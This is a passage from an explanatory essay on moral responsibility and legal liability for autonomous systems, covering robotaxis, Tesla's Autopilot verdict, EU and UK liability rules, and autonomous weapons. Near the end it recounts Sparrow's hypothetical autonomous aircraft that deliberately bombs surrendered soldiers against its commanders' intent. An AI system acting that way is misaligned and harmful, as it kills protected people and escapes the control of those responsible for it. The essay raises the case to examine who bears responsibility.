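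The sums of money were small and the stakes were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a bank or an airline would behave. The difference between rules and goals is more informative, because many narrow systems work from goals. For example, the owner of a pricing program only has to tell it to seek profit.

The experiments do not show that nobody was to blame for the cheating, because a participant who chose profit over accuracy could guess what would happen. But her motivation to prevent it seems to have weakened, and this is the kind of shortfall that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have in mind.

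### Either an accident or somebody's fault

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps. They first made the case in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) and developed it further in *Artificial agents* (2024).

They first argue that the definition of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but nobody can blame any human being for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and they hold that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

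The argument is valid, but defenders of the gap can respond in two ways. They can reject the principle that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it. A bankrupt man arguably still has a reason to repay his friend. They can also reject the argument's definition of a responsibility gap. Matthias wrote that it would be unjust to blame anyone for what a learning machine does, but he never wrote that blame would be fitting. If a responsibility gap is a harm for which blame only seems due, there is no contradiction.

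Veluwenkamp and Hindriks then explain why people might think someone is to blame when nobody is, or that nobody can be blamed when someone can. Some harms are accidents, but people easily conclude from an awful outcome that somebody must answer for it. A careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun suddenly blinded her has caused something terrible, but she has an excuse.

In other cases somebody is to blame indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he could have left it at home when he was still sober. Someone other than the person who acted can also be at fault. If someone tampers with your brakes, he is to blame for the crash even though you were driving. Similarly, safety officers who forget to install a guard on a factory machine are to blame when it injures someone, while the workers running it have an excuse.

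A driverless car has no operator, but it has designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators, whom Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers. If the enablers' negligence led to a crash, they are indirectly to blame. This also answers the worry that a company could use its machines to escape blame, since building a machine for that purpose would itself make the company blameworthy.

They suspect that the belief in responsibility gaps comes partly from a misleading comparison. People imagine a person in the machine's place, see that they would blame that person, and conclude that the same amount of blame must belong somewhere. But present machines cannot respond to moral reasons, so they resemble small children more than adults. When a toddler pushes a vase off a table, nobody thinks that some blame is missing because the toddler cannot bear it. The parents might be to blame if they should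 have moved the vase.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks believe the real problem is a control gap, in which an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. In their view, an agent has a control gap when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type, and the limit may be stricter for machines than for people.

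A control gap can exist without an accident. A drunk driver who gets home safely still had a control gap for the whole drive. Waymo's cars may have had one for as long as some of them drove past stopped school buses. The company knew of no collisions, so there was no known injury to blame anyone for, but if the risk to children was unacceptable, Waymo still had a duty to remove it.

They list four ways to close a control gap:

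- make the machine a moral agent, which nobody knows how to do at present;
- enable people to intervene effectively, which they call meaningful human control;
- add technical safeguards that prevent harm or limit it;
- change the circumstances in which the machine works, for instance by law.

At Knight Capital, a position limit that could block orders would have been a technical safeguard. California changed the circumstances in which Waymo's driverless cars operated by barring them from freeways. Neither measure requires deciding who is to blame, which is a considerable advantage of thinking about control first.

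The argument is weakest where it relies on the word "acceptable". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a similar objection to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who argued in 2016 that society already tolerates failures for which nobody is to blame. A bridge, for example, may collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller thought the same could be true of AI if engineers reduced the risk as far as technically feasible and shared it fairly. But engineers have long had standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas people still dispute what the standards for AI should be. If engineers alone decide what is feasible, they may clear themselves of blame in good faith. Courts learned this from medical cases, and they now rely less on doctors alone to say whether another doctor was negligent.

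### How much a person has to foresee

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally tolerable, and that a manager can be culpable if she puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say the same. They still disagree with Matthias about the first step of his argument, that responsibility requires knowledge and control. That step leaves open what a person must know and control.

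Matthias is concerned with particular events. He considers the reply that a manufacturer can at least know the statistics, for example that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses it because knowing this does not ensure that any given lift will avoid a mistake.

But people often hold someone responsible for an event that he could not have predicted in detail. An engineer who designs a weak bridge does not know which lorry will bring it down, or when. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure and did not know it was coming, but he knew that he might have one and decided to drive. The chapter concludes that a person can be responsible for a harm he could not control once it was under way, provided that he knowingly took the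 risk.

The chapter then applies this to the owner of a self-driving car and to an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon, and calls the user the most obvious culprit. This goes too far for the car, because a risk must be unreasonable as well as foreseeable to make someone blameworthy. Someone who calls a robotaxi knows that it might hit a cyclist, but a taxi with a human driver might too, and Waymo's figures suggest that the human driver is more likely to. The passenger apparently did not take an unreasonable risk, unlike the driver with epilepsy.

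If responsibility requires foresight of the particular event, Matthias's third step follows, but the drunk driver and the bridge engineer are then innocent too, which hardly anyone will accept. If it requires only that a person could foresee the kind of harm and could decide whether to release the machine, the third step fails for most of Matthias's own examples. The maker of a robot dog that moves around a home can easily foresee that it might run into a child, and can limit its speed or warn the parents.

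The remaining harms are of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a responsibility gap in such cases, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call them accidents. Nobody is to blame under either description, so the disagreement is largely about what to call these cases.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it and when it happened. Waymo's school-bus fault was a surprise if one describes it as a side effect of the rule about priority vehicles. Described more broadly, as a car failing to wait for a stopped school bus, it is a danger that any developer should test for. Once the engineers had found the cause, the company could no longer plead ignorance about later violations of the same kind.

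A machine that keeps learning while in use could do more things that nobody could have foreseen. But its maker chose to let it keep learning, and could have restricted what it was able to change. For example, a lift controller that can change only where idle lifts wait will at worst make people wait longer.

### When people want someone to punish

The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a robot does serious harm, people will want to punish someone even if nobody deserves it. He called this mismatch the retribution gap. He feared that the public would look for scapegoats and lose confidence in the law, but he also saw an opportunity for reformers who want societies to rely less on punishment.

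Even if responsibility gaps are incoherent, Danaher's claim can still be true, because it is about people's desire to punish, and people can desire the impossible. His claim fits the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, in which people blamed a driver most for a crash that she could not reasonably have avoided. But the experiment did not measure whether people wanted to punish anyone, so it supports his claim only indirectly.

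*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this prospect as less worrying. It argues that people hold each other responsible partly to prevent a harm from happening again, and that a programmer can often prevent this by correcting the software, without anyone being punished. It also argues that people hold each other responsible to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can do as well. The point about software is fair, since a company can correct a whole fleet at once, but somebody must have a motive to make the correction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can systematically escape blame will try less hard to be safe. A family also does not learn from a funeral why their son died or who decided to take the risk.

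The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the argument for a different reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies, and that it includes demanding correction for the future as well as blame for the past. This describes well what regulators do when they order a recall. It is less clear that correcting a machine counts as holding it responsible, since people who repair a toaster do not usually think they are holding it responsible.

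The dispute led one participant, Veluwenkamp (2025), to call the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and propose two replacements in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*. The first, an epistemic responsibility gap, is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and the ferry disaster is a good example. The second, a control misalignment, is a faulty distribution of control. Uber's test programme in Tempe seems to fit this description, since the company relied so heavily on one driver to stop the car. Investigators can reduce an epistemic gap by collecting better evidence, but a company has to redesign its system to correct a misalignment.

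### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace argument with proof. Their preprint studies groups in which people and AI programs act together, and asks whether anyone can divide responsibility for an outcome among the members in a fair way. A fair division has to meet four conditions:

- only members who influenced the outcome receive a share;
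- no member's share exceeds the probability with which she could foresee the outcome, given what she knew and did;
- at least one member's share is large enough to matter;
- the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and programs form a loop in which each reacts to the others. A doctor might read a program's advice and enter a new diagnosis, which changes the program's next advice. A program's autonomy in this model is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it does things its supervisor would not have approved, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of hers. Let A be the lowest autonomy of any program in the loop, and let c be the total number of people and programs in it.

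Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − A. No share can then exceed 1 − A, and all the shares together cannot exceed c × (1 − A). But they have to add up to 1, so a fair division is impossible whenever

A > 1 − 1/c

For a loop of three members, the limit on A is about 0.67. One of the paper's examples has eight trading programs and ten people. Its smallest loop has three members, and A is 0.621. The members' shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.379, or 1.137, which is just enough to cover all the responsibility. If A rose to 0.7, the shares could reach only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to no one. According to the paper, more audits would help only if they also made the programs less autonomous.

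The proof also assumes that each program behaves like a mixture of a policy that people approve and one of its own, although the paper argues that an approximate mixture is enough. It requires that a member can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if she influences it. Finally, the loop must settle down, so the theorem may well not cover the flash crash of 2010, in which selling and trading volume drove each other up.

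None of the paper's realistic examples crosses the limit. A hospital group with a diagnostic program and a treatment program has an A of 0.175, far below 0.67. The theorem does not apply to a government office where officials review everything the AI systems produce and the systems do not react to the officials, because there is no loop. Only the trading group exceeds the limit, and only after its programs' autonomy is turned up. The values are also assumed, not measured. The paper states that its test of the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups checks the model's consistency, not its fit to real systems.

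A typical narrow system would probably stay below the limit too. The learning lift and its passengers form a kind of loop, since the controller and the passengers adapt to each other. If they count as two members, the limit is 0.5. A lift can do little except travel to a floor and wait there, and a building manager would approve of nearly all its movements. The lift would therefore score low on unapproved actions, and A would be low however independently the controller learned.

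The limit may also not mark the point where responsibility fails, because shares can go to programs as well as to people. In the hospital example, the loop consists of one doctor and two programs. The doctor's share can be at most 82.5%, so the programs must carry at least 17.5% between them. The paper counts this as a legitimate division, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks, as Matthias does, that the question is which human should be held responsible.

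The formula also makes larger loops easier to deal with. With ten members the limit rises to 0.9, because more people and programs can each take a small share. This seems to imply that a company could solve its accountability problem by involving more staff, but experience with large bureaucracies suggests the opposite.

The requirement that the shares add up to 100% assumes that there is responsibility to assign for every outcome. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny this, saying that some harms are mere accidents. The theorem therefore cannot be used against them. Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider a weaker requirement. If only half of the responsibility must be assigned, the limit for three members rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

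The condition on foresight causes the most serious difficulty. Suppose a drunk man driving home alone has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and he does. The condition limits his share of the responsibility to at most 0.1%, but the shares must add up to 100% and there is nobody else to take the rest. The conditions therefore conflict even in a case with one person, an ordinary car and no AI. The paper's proof that a fair division exists below the limit avoids such cases by requiring the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1, which they rarely will when an accident is unlikely. Most people would say that the drunk driver is fully responsible because he should not have taken the risk.

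## How the law assigns liability for autonomous systems

Courts can order someone to pay for an injury without deciding who deserves blame for it. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, his employer usually has to pay, even if it trained and supervised him well. So whether a person hurt by an autonomous machine is compensated depends less on whether responsibility gaps exist than on which liability rules apply and what she has to prove.

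### Three bases of liability

Negligence is the usual basis for claims after road accidents. The injured person must prove that the other party owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her damage. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message is negligent. If an unforeseeable heart attack caused the collision, the driver was not negligent, and the pedestrian may have to bear her own losses.

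In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. American law recognises three kinds of defect. If one kettle's handle breaks off because of a bad weld, that kettle has a manufacturing defect. If the lid falls off every kettle of that model during pouring, the model has a design defect. A kettle can also be defective because the maker failed to warn that its sides get hot enough to burn.

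Under strict liability, a person must pay for certain harms however careful they were. For example, a firm that cracks a neighbour's wall by blasting rock must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Product liability, which lawyers often call strict too, is only partly so for design defects. Courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative was available, which is close to asking whether the designers took enough care.

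### Foreseeability and the C-Path example

Negligence law generally limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Scherer illustrates the difficulty of applying this limit to autonomous systems with C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer from images of tissue. Pathologists suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, together with the cancer cells might improve such predictions. In a large study using C-Path, the stroma proved a better guide than the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion.

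Scherer explains that an AI program can search far more possibilities than a person and does not share people's preconceptions. Companies value this, so they may deliberately build systems whose particular actions they can't foresee. He worries that a court might treat a learning system's experience after sale as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original wrongdoer from liability. For example, a garage that forgets to lock a customer's car may not be liable if a thief takes it and deliberately runs somebody over. If courts treated a system's experience after sale the same way, victims might have nobody to claim compensation from.

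C-Path is a weak example of this danger, because its surprise was a harmless, useful discovery. Such a program is more likely to cause harm through a wrong prediction, which anyone could foresee. Courts also tend to require foresight of the kind of harm rather than of the exact events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workers had left open. The lamp exploded and burned him badly. Nobody had expected an explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. Similarly, a robotaxi company could hardly argue that it did not foresee a car hitting a pedestrian.

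Foreseeability is a more serious obstacle in claims against firms further from the accident. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers know how they will use it but may not know its weaknesses. Some risks arise only when several firms' products interact. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on one company makes it liable for things it neither knew about nor controlled. This is a good reason not to put all the blame on one company, but a weaker reason not to make it pay the victim first, because it can then claim contributions from the others.

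### Liability for dangerous animals

Courts dealt with unpredictable things that act on their own long before computers existed. Under the traditional common law, anyone who kept an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, had to pay for the harm it did, however careful he had been. The keeper of a dog or a cow was strictly liable for an attack only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous.

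In 1957 an English court applied this rule to a circus elephant that everyone agreed was tame. A small dog barked at the elephant, and the elephant chased it and knocked over a booth, injuring a performer inside. The circus had to pay because it had chosen to keep an elephant, even though nobody could have predicted that this one would do such a thing that day.

The rule shows that the law can assign liability without requiring anyone to predict a particular act, which Matthias thought the makers of learning machines could not do. A legislature could treat robotaxis like elephants and learning lifts like cows. But it would be odd to class robotaxis as exceptionally dangerous if they injure fewer people than human drivers do, unless the same rule applied to ordinary cars. Unlike an elephant, a robotaxi also has a maker that designed it and can change its software at any time. If only the keeper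 had to pay, the company best able to prevent the next accident would not be liable.

### What counts as a defect

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) summarises the two tests Florida courts use for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it.

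Both tests are hard to apply to a driverless car. Few people have a settled expectation of what the car will do when a cyclist swerves. To propose an alternative design, an expert needs access to the software and time to understand it, and neural networks are especially hard to understand.

It is also unclear what the court should compare the car with. Suppose that a robotaxi from a fleet with a better injury record than human drivers hits a woman whom almost any human driver would have seen. National Law Review reports that scholars have discussed a "reasonable computer driver" standard, modelled on the reasonable human driver, but that legislatures have not adopted it. Courts applying such a standard would still have to decide whether to judge the fleet's overall record or the car's performance in the single crash. A compensation claim is about the single crash, but a rule that treated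 every failure as a defect would in effect be strict liability.

Changes made after sale also complicate liability. Under a Florida statute, courts must judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made, not when the injury happened, so the maker of a 2019 car is protected from comparison with 2026 cars. It is unclear when a robotaxi was "made" if its software changed last month. If courts use the date it left the factory, the maker might escape liability for a fault it introduced later, such as Waymo's school-bus fault. It makes more sense to treat each update as a new act of design, but older statutes were not written with this in mind.

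### One crash in three legal systems

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, Maria, as she crosses a street at dusk. Her medical bills and lost wages come to 100,000 dollars, euros or pounds. One company made the taxi and its software, which it updated two weeks ago, and another operates the taxi. Nobody was inside, and nobody knows yet why the taxi failed to brake.

In the United States, Maria's claim depends mainly on state law, because Congress has passed no liability statute for self-driving cars. She could sue the operator for negligence, for instance for ignoring earlier near misses, and the maker for selling a defective product. Either way, she has to prove the fault or defect and that it caused her injury, which probably means hiring experts. If a jury found her 20% responsible because she was looking at her phone, most states would reduce her award by that share, to 80,000.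 Most such claims settle before trial, and an operator may settle to keep its software out of court.

In the European Union (EU), product liability still follows a directive from 1985. The maker pays if the taxi was defective, but Maria has to prove the defect, her damage and the link between them. The maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the taxi on the market. It could use this defence if a later update introduced the fault.

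The new Product Liability Directive closes this gap. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. "Product" now includes software, as Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes. A maker can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if the defect came from software or updates under the maker's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective.

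The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes Maria's task easier too. Once she has a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the taxi obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, she may have to show only that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions, for example with data showing that she stepped out too late for any car to stop.

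The maker does not have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence seems well suited to learning machines, although member states may restrict it. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a maker can't rely on its own ignorance. The defence would probably fail if a self-driving taxi didn't detect a pedestrian at dusk, because developers have known about that danger for years.

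Maria might never need the Directive. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, and must carry insurance. The insurer would pay her and could then try to recover the money from the maker.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A negligence claim against the taxi's operator therefore still depends on national law. The withdrawal matters little to Maria, who has other ways to claim. It matters more when a biased program rejects someone's job application,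 because the Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

Great Britain has the simplest rule for the victim. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays when the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove a defect or negligence, though the insurer can pay less if the victim was partly at fault. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the maker.

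The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out which vehicles count as self-driving and who is responsible for them. Reed and colleagues describe its certification schemes for vehicles and operators, which include what is effectively a driving test for the vehicles. To pass, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must keep each authorised vehicle up to that standard, and a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. A pedestrian injured by a vehicle that is not yet authorised has to rely on ordinary negligence law and motor insurance.

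| Rules | Who pays Maria | What she must prove | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Operator or maker, usually through an insurer | Negligence or a defect, and that it caused her injury | In force, with differences between states |
| EU, 1985 directive | Maker | Defect, damage and the link between them | In force |
| EU, Directive 2024/2853 | Maker | The same, but a court may presume the defect or the link | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
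| Great Britain | The vehicle's insurer | That the taxi caused the accident while driving itself | Awaiting the full authorisation scheme |

### The verdict against Tesla

A defect claim can take a lot of work, as one American case shows. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes the crash in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was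 badly hurt.

Autopilot is a level-two system, so McGee had a duty to watch the road. Both sides accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused it. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this was open to dispute, partly because McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but sent the claims about design and warnings to a jury.

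The victims' lawyers said the car should have had a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that its car met industry standards. Judge Bloom had already ruled that meeting such standards is evidence of a sound design but not proof.

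The victims' evidence was stronger on where Autopilot could be used than on braking or causation. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with limited access, yet the car let McGee switch it on elsewhere. The victims' lawyers said Cadillac already restricted its own system to suitable roads. On braking, their experts could not name a 2019 car that would have stopped. Causation was the hardest point to prove. Mary Cummings, one of the experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

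Tesla's records helped the victims. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He often regained access by stopping, putting the car into park and driving off again. Because Tesla had recorded this behaviour, it was difficult for the company to claim that it could not have foreseen a careless driver.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla had to pay compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The compensation covers only Tesla's share. If $42.6 million is 33% of the victims' losses, the jury put the total at about $129 million. McGee had settled with the victims before the trial, so the amount they received of the remaining $86 million depended on his settlement. Under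 the new EU Directive, by contrast, a maker can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third person also contributed to the accident.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision published in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups call large awards in such cases an "innovation tax" that will discourage companies from adding safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley (2026) in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Both effects are possible, and a single verdict is not enough to measure either. On 9 November 2026, more than seven years after the crash, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks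 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

Much of the appeal concerns punitive damages. Tesla (2025) argued that Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court had rejected them on a nearly identical record. It also argued that Florida law limits them to three times the compensation that Tesla itself owes, which would cut the $200 million in punitive damages to about $128 million and the whole award to about $170 million. If the limit were based on the victims' full losses instead, it would be about $387 million and the $200 million could stand. Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the lower limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

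The Tesla case shows that a jury can divide fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system, whereas prosecutors in the Uber case charged only the safety driver. The Tesla case is a less direct guide to robotaxis, because the company's main defence was that McGee should have been watching. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which Tesla won after the jury heard that the driver had been drinking. A robotaxi company has no driver to blame, so a jury would have fewer parties to divide the fault among.

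### Traffic tickets and safety cases

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has let them issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the company instead. National Law Review gives making illegal U-turns, blocking intersections and passing a stopped school bus as examples of violations. Companies must also provide an emergency hotline and be able to move their cars out of an area within two minutes of a police request.

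These notices do not directly help someone like Maria. The state uses them when deciding on permits, so they are useful for preventing injuries. A company can receive one before anyone is hurt, whereas a compensation claim requires an injury. Waymo's school-bus violations, for example, gave nobody an ordinary claim for damages, but if an officer saw such a violation today, it could count against the company's permit.

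A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case", a detailed argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough. It would also override conflicting state bans. Representative Robert Latta introduced the bill in February, and a House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, but in the spring it was still waiting for a vote in the full committee. The bill contains no new liability rules, and victims could still sue over a car that met every federal requirement.

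### Lighter liability for certified systems

Scherer proposes a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would be strictly liable. A company could still sell an uncertified system if it was willing to pay for all the harm the system caused. Legislatures would set the general aims, the agency would write the detailed rules, and courts would assign responsibility after an accident.

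The proposal sensibly divides the work between an agency and the courts. An agency can employ engineers and examine a system before it hurts anybody, whereas a jury sees it once, years later. Strict liability for uncertified systems would also spare victims from having to find a defect in a system that no outsider has checked.

But the plan makes it harder for people injured by certified systems to get compensation. If Maria's taxi had a certificate, she might have to prove that the company was negligent. The agency would also have to deal with software updates. If it had approved Waymo's cars in July 2025, the August update would have introduced the school-bus fault into certified cars. The agency could examine every update, which would delay urgent repairs, or let companies certify small changes themselves, which would also let them decide which changes counted as small.

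It would be better to use certification as permission to operate and keep the victim's claim separate, as British law does. Lower insurance premiums for certified systems, for example, could provide the incentive that Scherer wants.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance suits autonomous systems because an insurer can set premiums from a fleet's average accident rate. The insurer can also charge careless operators more, which gives them a reason to improve without anyone having to prove fault.

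The amount of insurance that states require may be too low. National Law Review reports that California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of insurance for driverless testing. That would easily pay for Maria's injuries. But the jury in the Tesla case put two victims' losses at about $129 million, and $5 million is less than 4% of that. A large company could pay the rest itself, but a small one might go bankrupt.

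Shared software also makes autonomous fleets harder to insure. Ordinary car accidents happen largely independently of each other, so an insurer can use the premiums of many careful drivers to pay for a few crashes. But one bad update could cause hundreds of crashes across a fleet in a day. Insurers can limit this risk by passing part of it to other insurers, and governments can cover losses as a last resort, as they do for nuclear operators. A new type of machine is harder to insure than a robotaxi because insurers have no accident record to base a price on.

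### Making the machine liable

A more radical proposal is to make the machine a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that the robots could be held responsible for damage they cause. Legal personhood does not require a mind. Companies already have it, and they can own property, sign contracts and be sued.

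A machine can pay damages only if someone gives it money. If the law required the owner to set aside enough money for accidents, this would amount to compulsory insurance. If it did not, making the machine a legal person would help the owner avoid paying. For example, a taxi firm could make each of its cars a separate legal person with $50,000. Maria would then lose half her compensation while the firm kept its profits.

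Taxi owners have used ordinary companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi claimed that the man behind the business had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that the claim, as presented, was not enough to make the owner pay personally. Legal personhood for machines would let every operator do the same, without giving victims anything they could not get from a well-funded insurance scheme.

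### Compensation without blame

The British rule compensates victims without settling who, if anyone, is morally responsible. An insurer would pay Maria even if every engineer had acted faultlessly and no one could have foreseen the crash, whether or not a responsibility gap exists.

Several kinds of harm remain outside such schemes. Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses, such as those of an executive who misses a meeting because of a lift controlled by learning software. Customers who pay too much because two pricing programs have learned to keep prices high would have to rely on competition law, and might never discover the loss. In both cases the type of harm is the obstacle to compensation, and deciding who was morally to blame would not remove that obstacle.

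The law still has to assign blame when it punishes. About 82% of the award against Tesla is punitive damages, which neither an insurance scheme nor strict liability can justify, because a jury has to decide that the company behaved very badly. Payment can also end an inquiry too soon. If an insurer pays Maria quickly and settles privately with the maker, she may never learn why the taxi failed to brake, and other companies may repeat the mistake. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by creating inspectors who investigate such incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame.

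## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon that kills someone may be doing exactly what its makers intended, whereas a death caused by a driverless taxi means something has gone wrong. Compensation and insurance therefore resolve much less in war than on the road. The harder questions are whether a person judged the strike to be right and lawful, and whether that person could foresee what the weapon would hit.

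### Between launch and strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries an explosive, circles over an area and dives into a target when it finds one. An officer decides whether to launch it, where and how long it will search, and what kind of target it will look for. The munition then flies to the area, compares what its sensors detect with a stored description, picks an object that matches and attacks it. The officer can call some models back, as long as the radio link works. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who uses such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

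Autonomous weapons have existed for decades and do not need AI. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for signals from air-defence radars and flies into their source.

Governments have spent years working on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), mainly in a group of governmental experts (GGE) that meets in Geneva under a UN weapons convention. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand.

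In September 2026, the group's chair said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers built it for, according to an automatic transcript from the UN. He also distinguished between a group of targets that people have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. If an officer sees four tanks at a river crossing and sends a weapon to destroy those four, she has chosen the targets. If she sends it to destroy any tanks it finds in the valley, the weapon chooses them and falls under the definition.

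### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Sparrow thinks that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers three candidates for that responsibility.

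Sparrow first considers blaming the programmer. He argues that if the makers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army took over the responsibility by using it anyway. An autonomous machine will also make choices that its makers neither intended nor foresaw. He compares blaming the makers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for the effects of simple weapons, just as an artillery officer is responsible for a shell even when it lands in the wrong place. But an autonomous aircraft, unlike a shell, makes choices. The more it decides for itself, the less the commander's order to fly the mission determines what happens, and the less fair it is to blame the commander.

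The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding something responsible makes sense only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. No existing machine seems to have that ability. He concludes that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but should not be held fully responsible for their actions.

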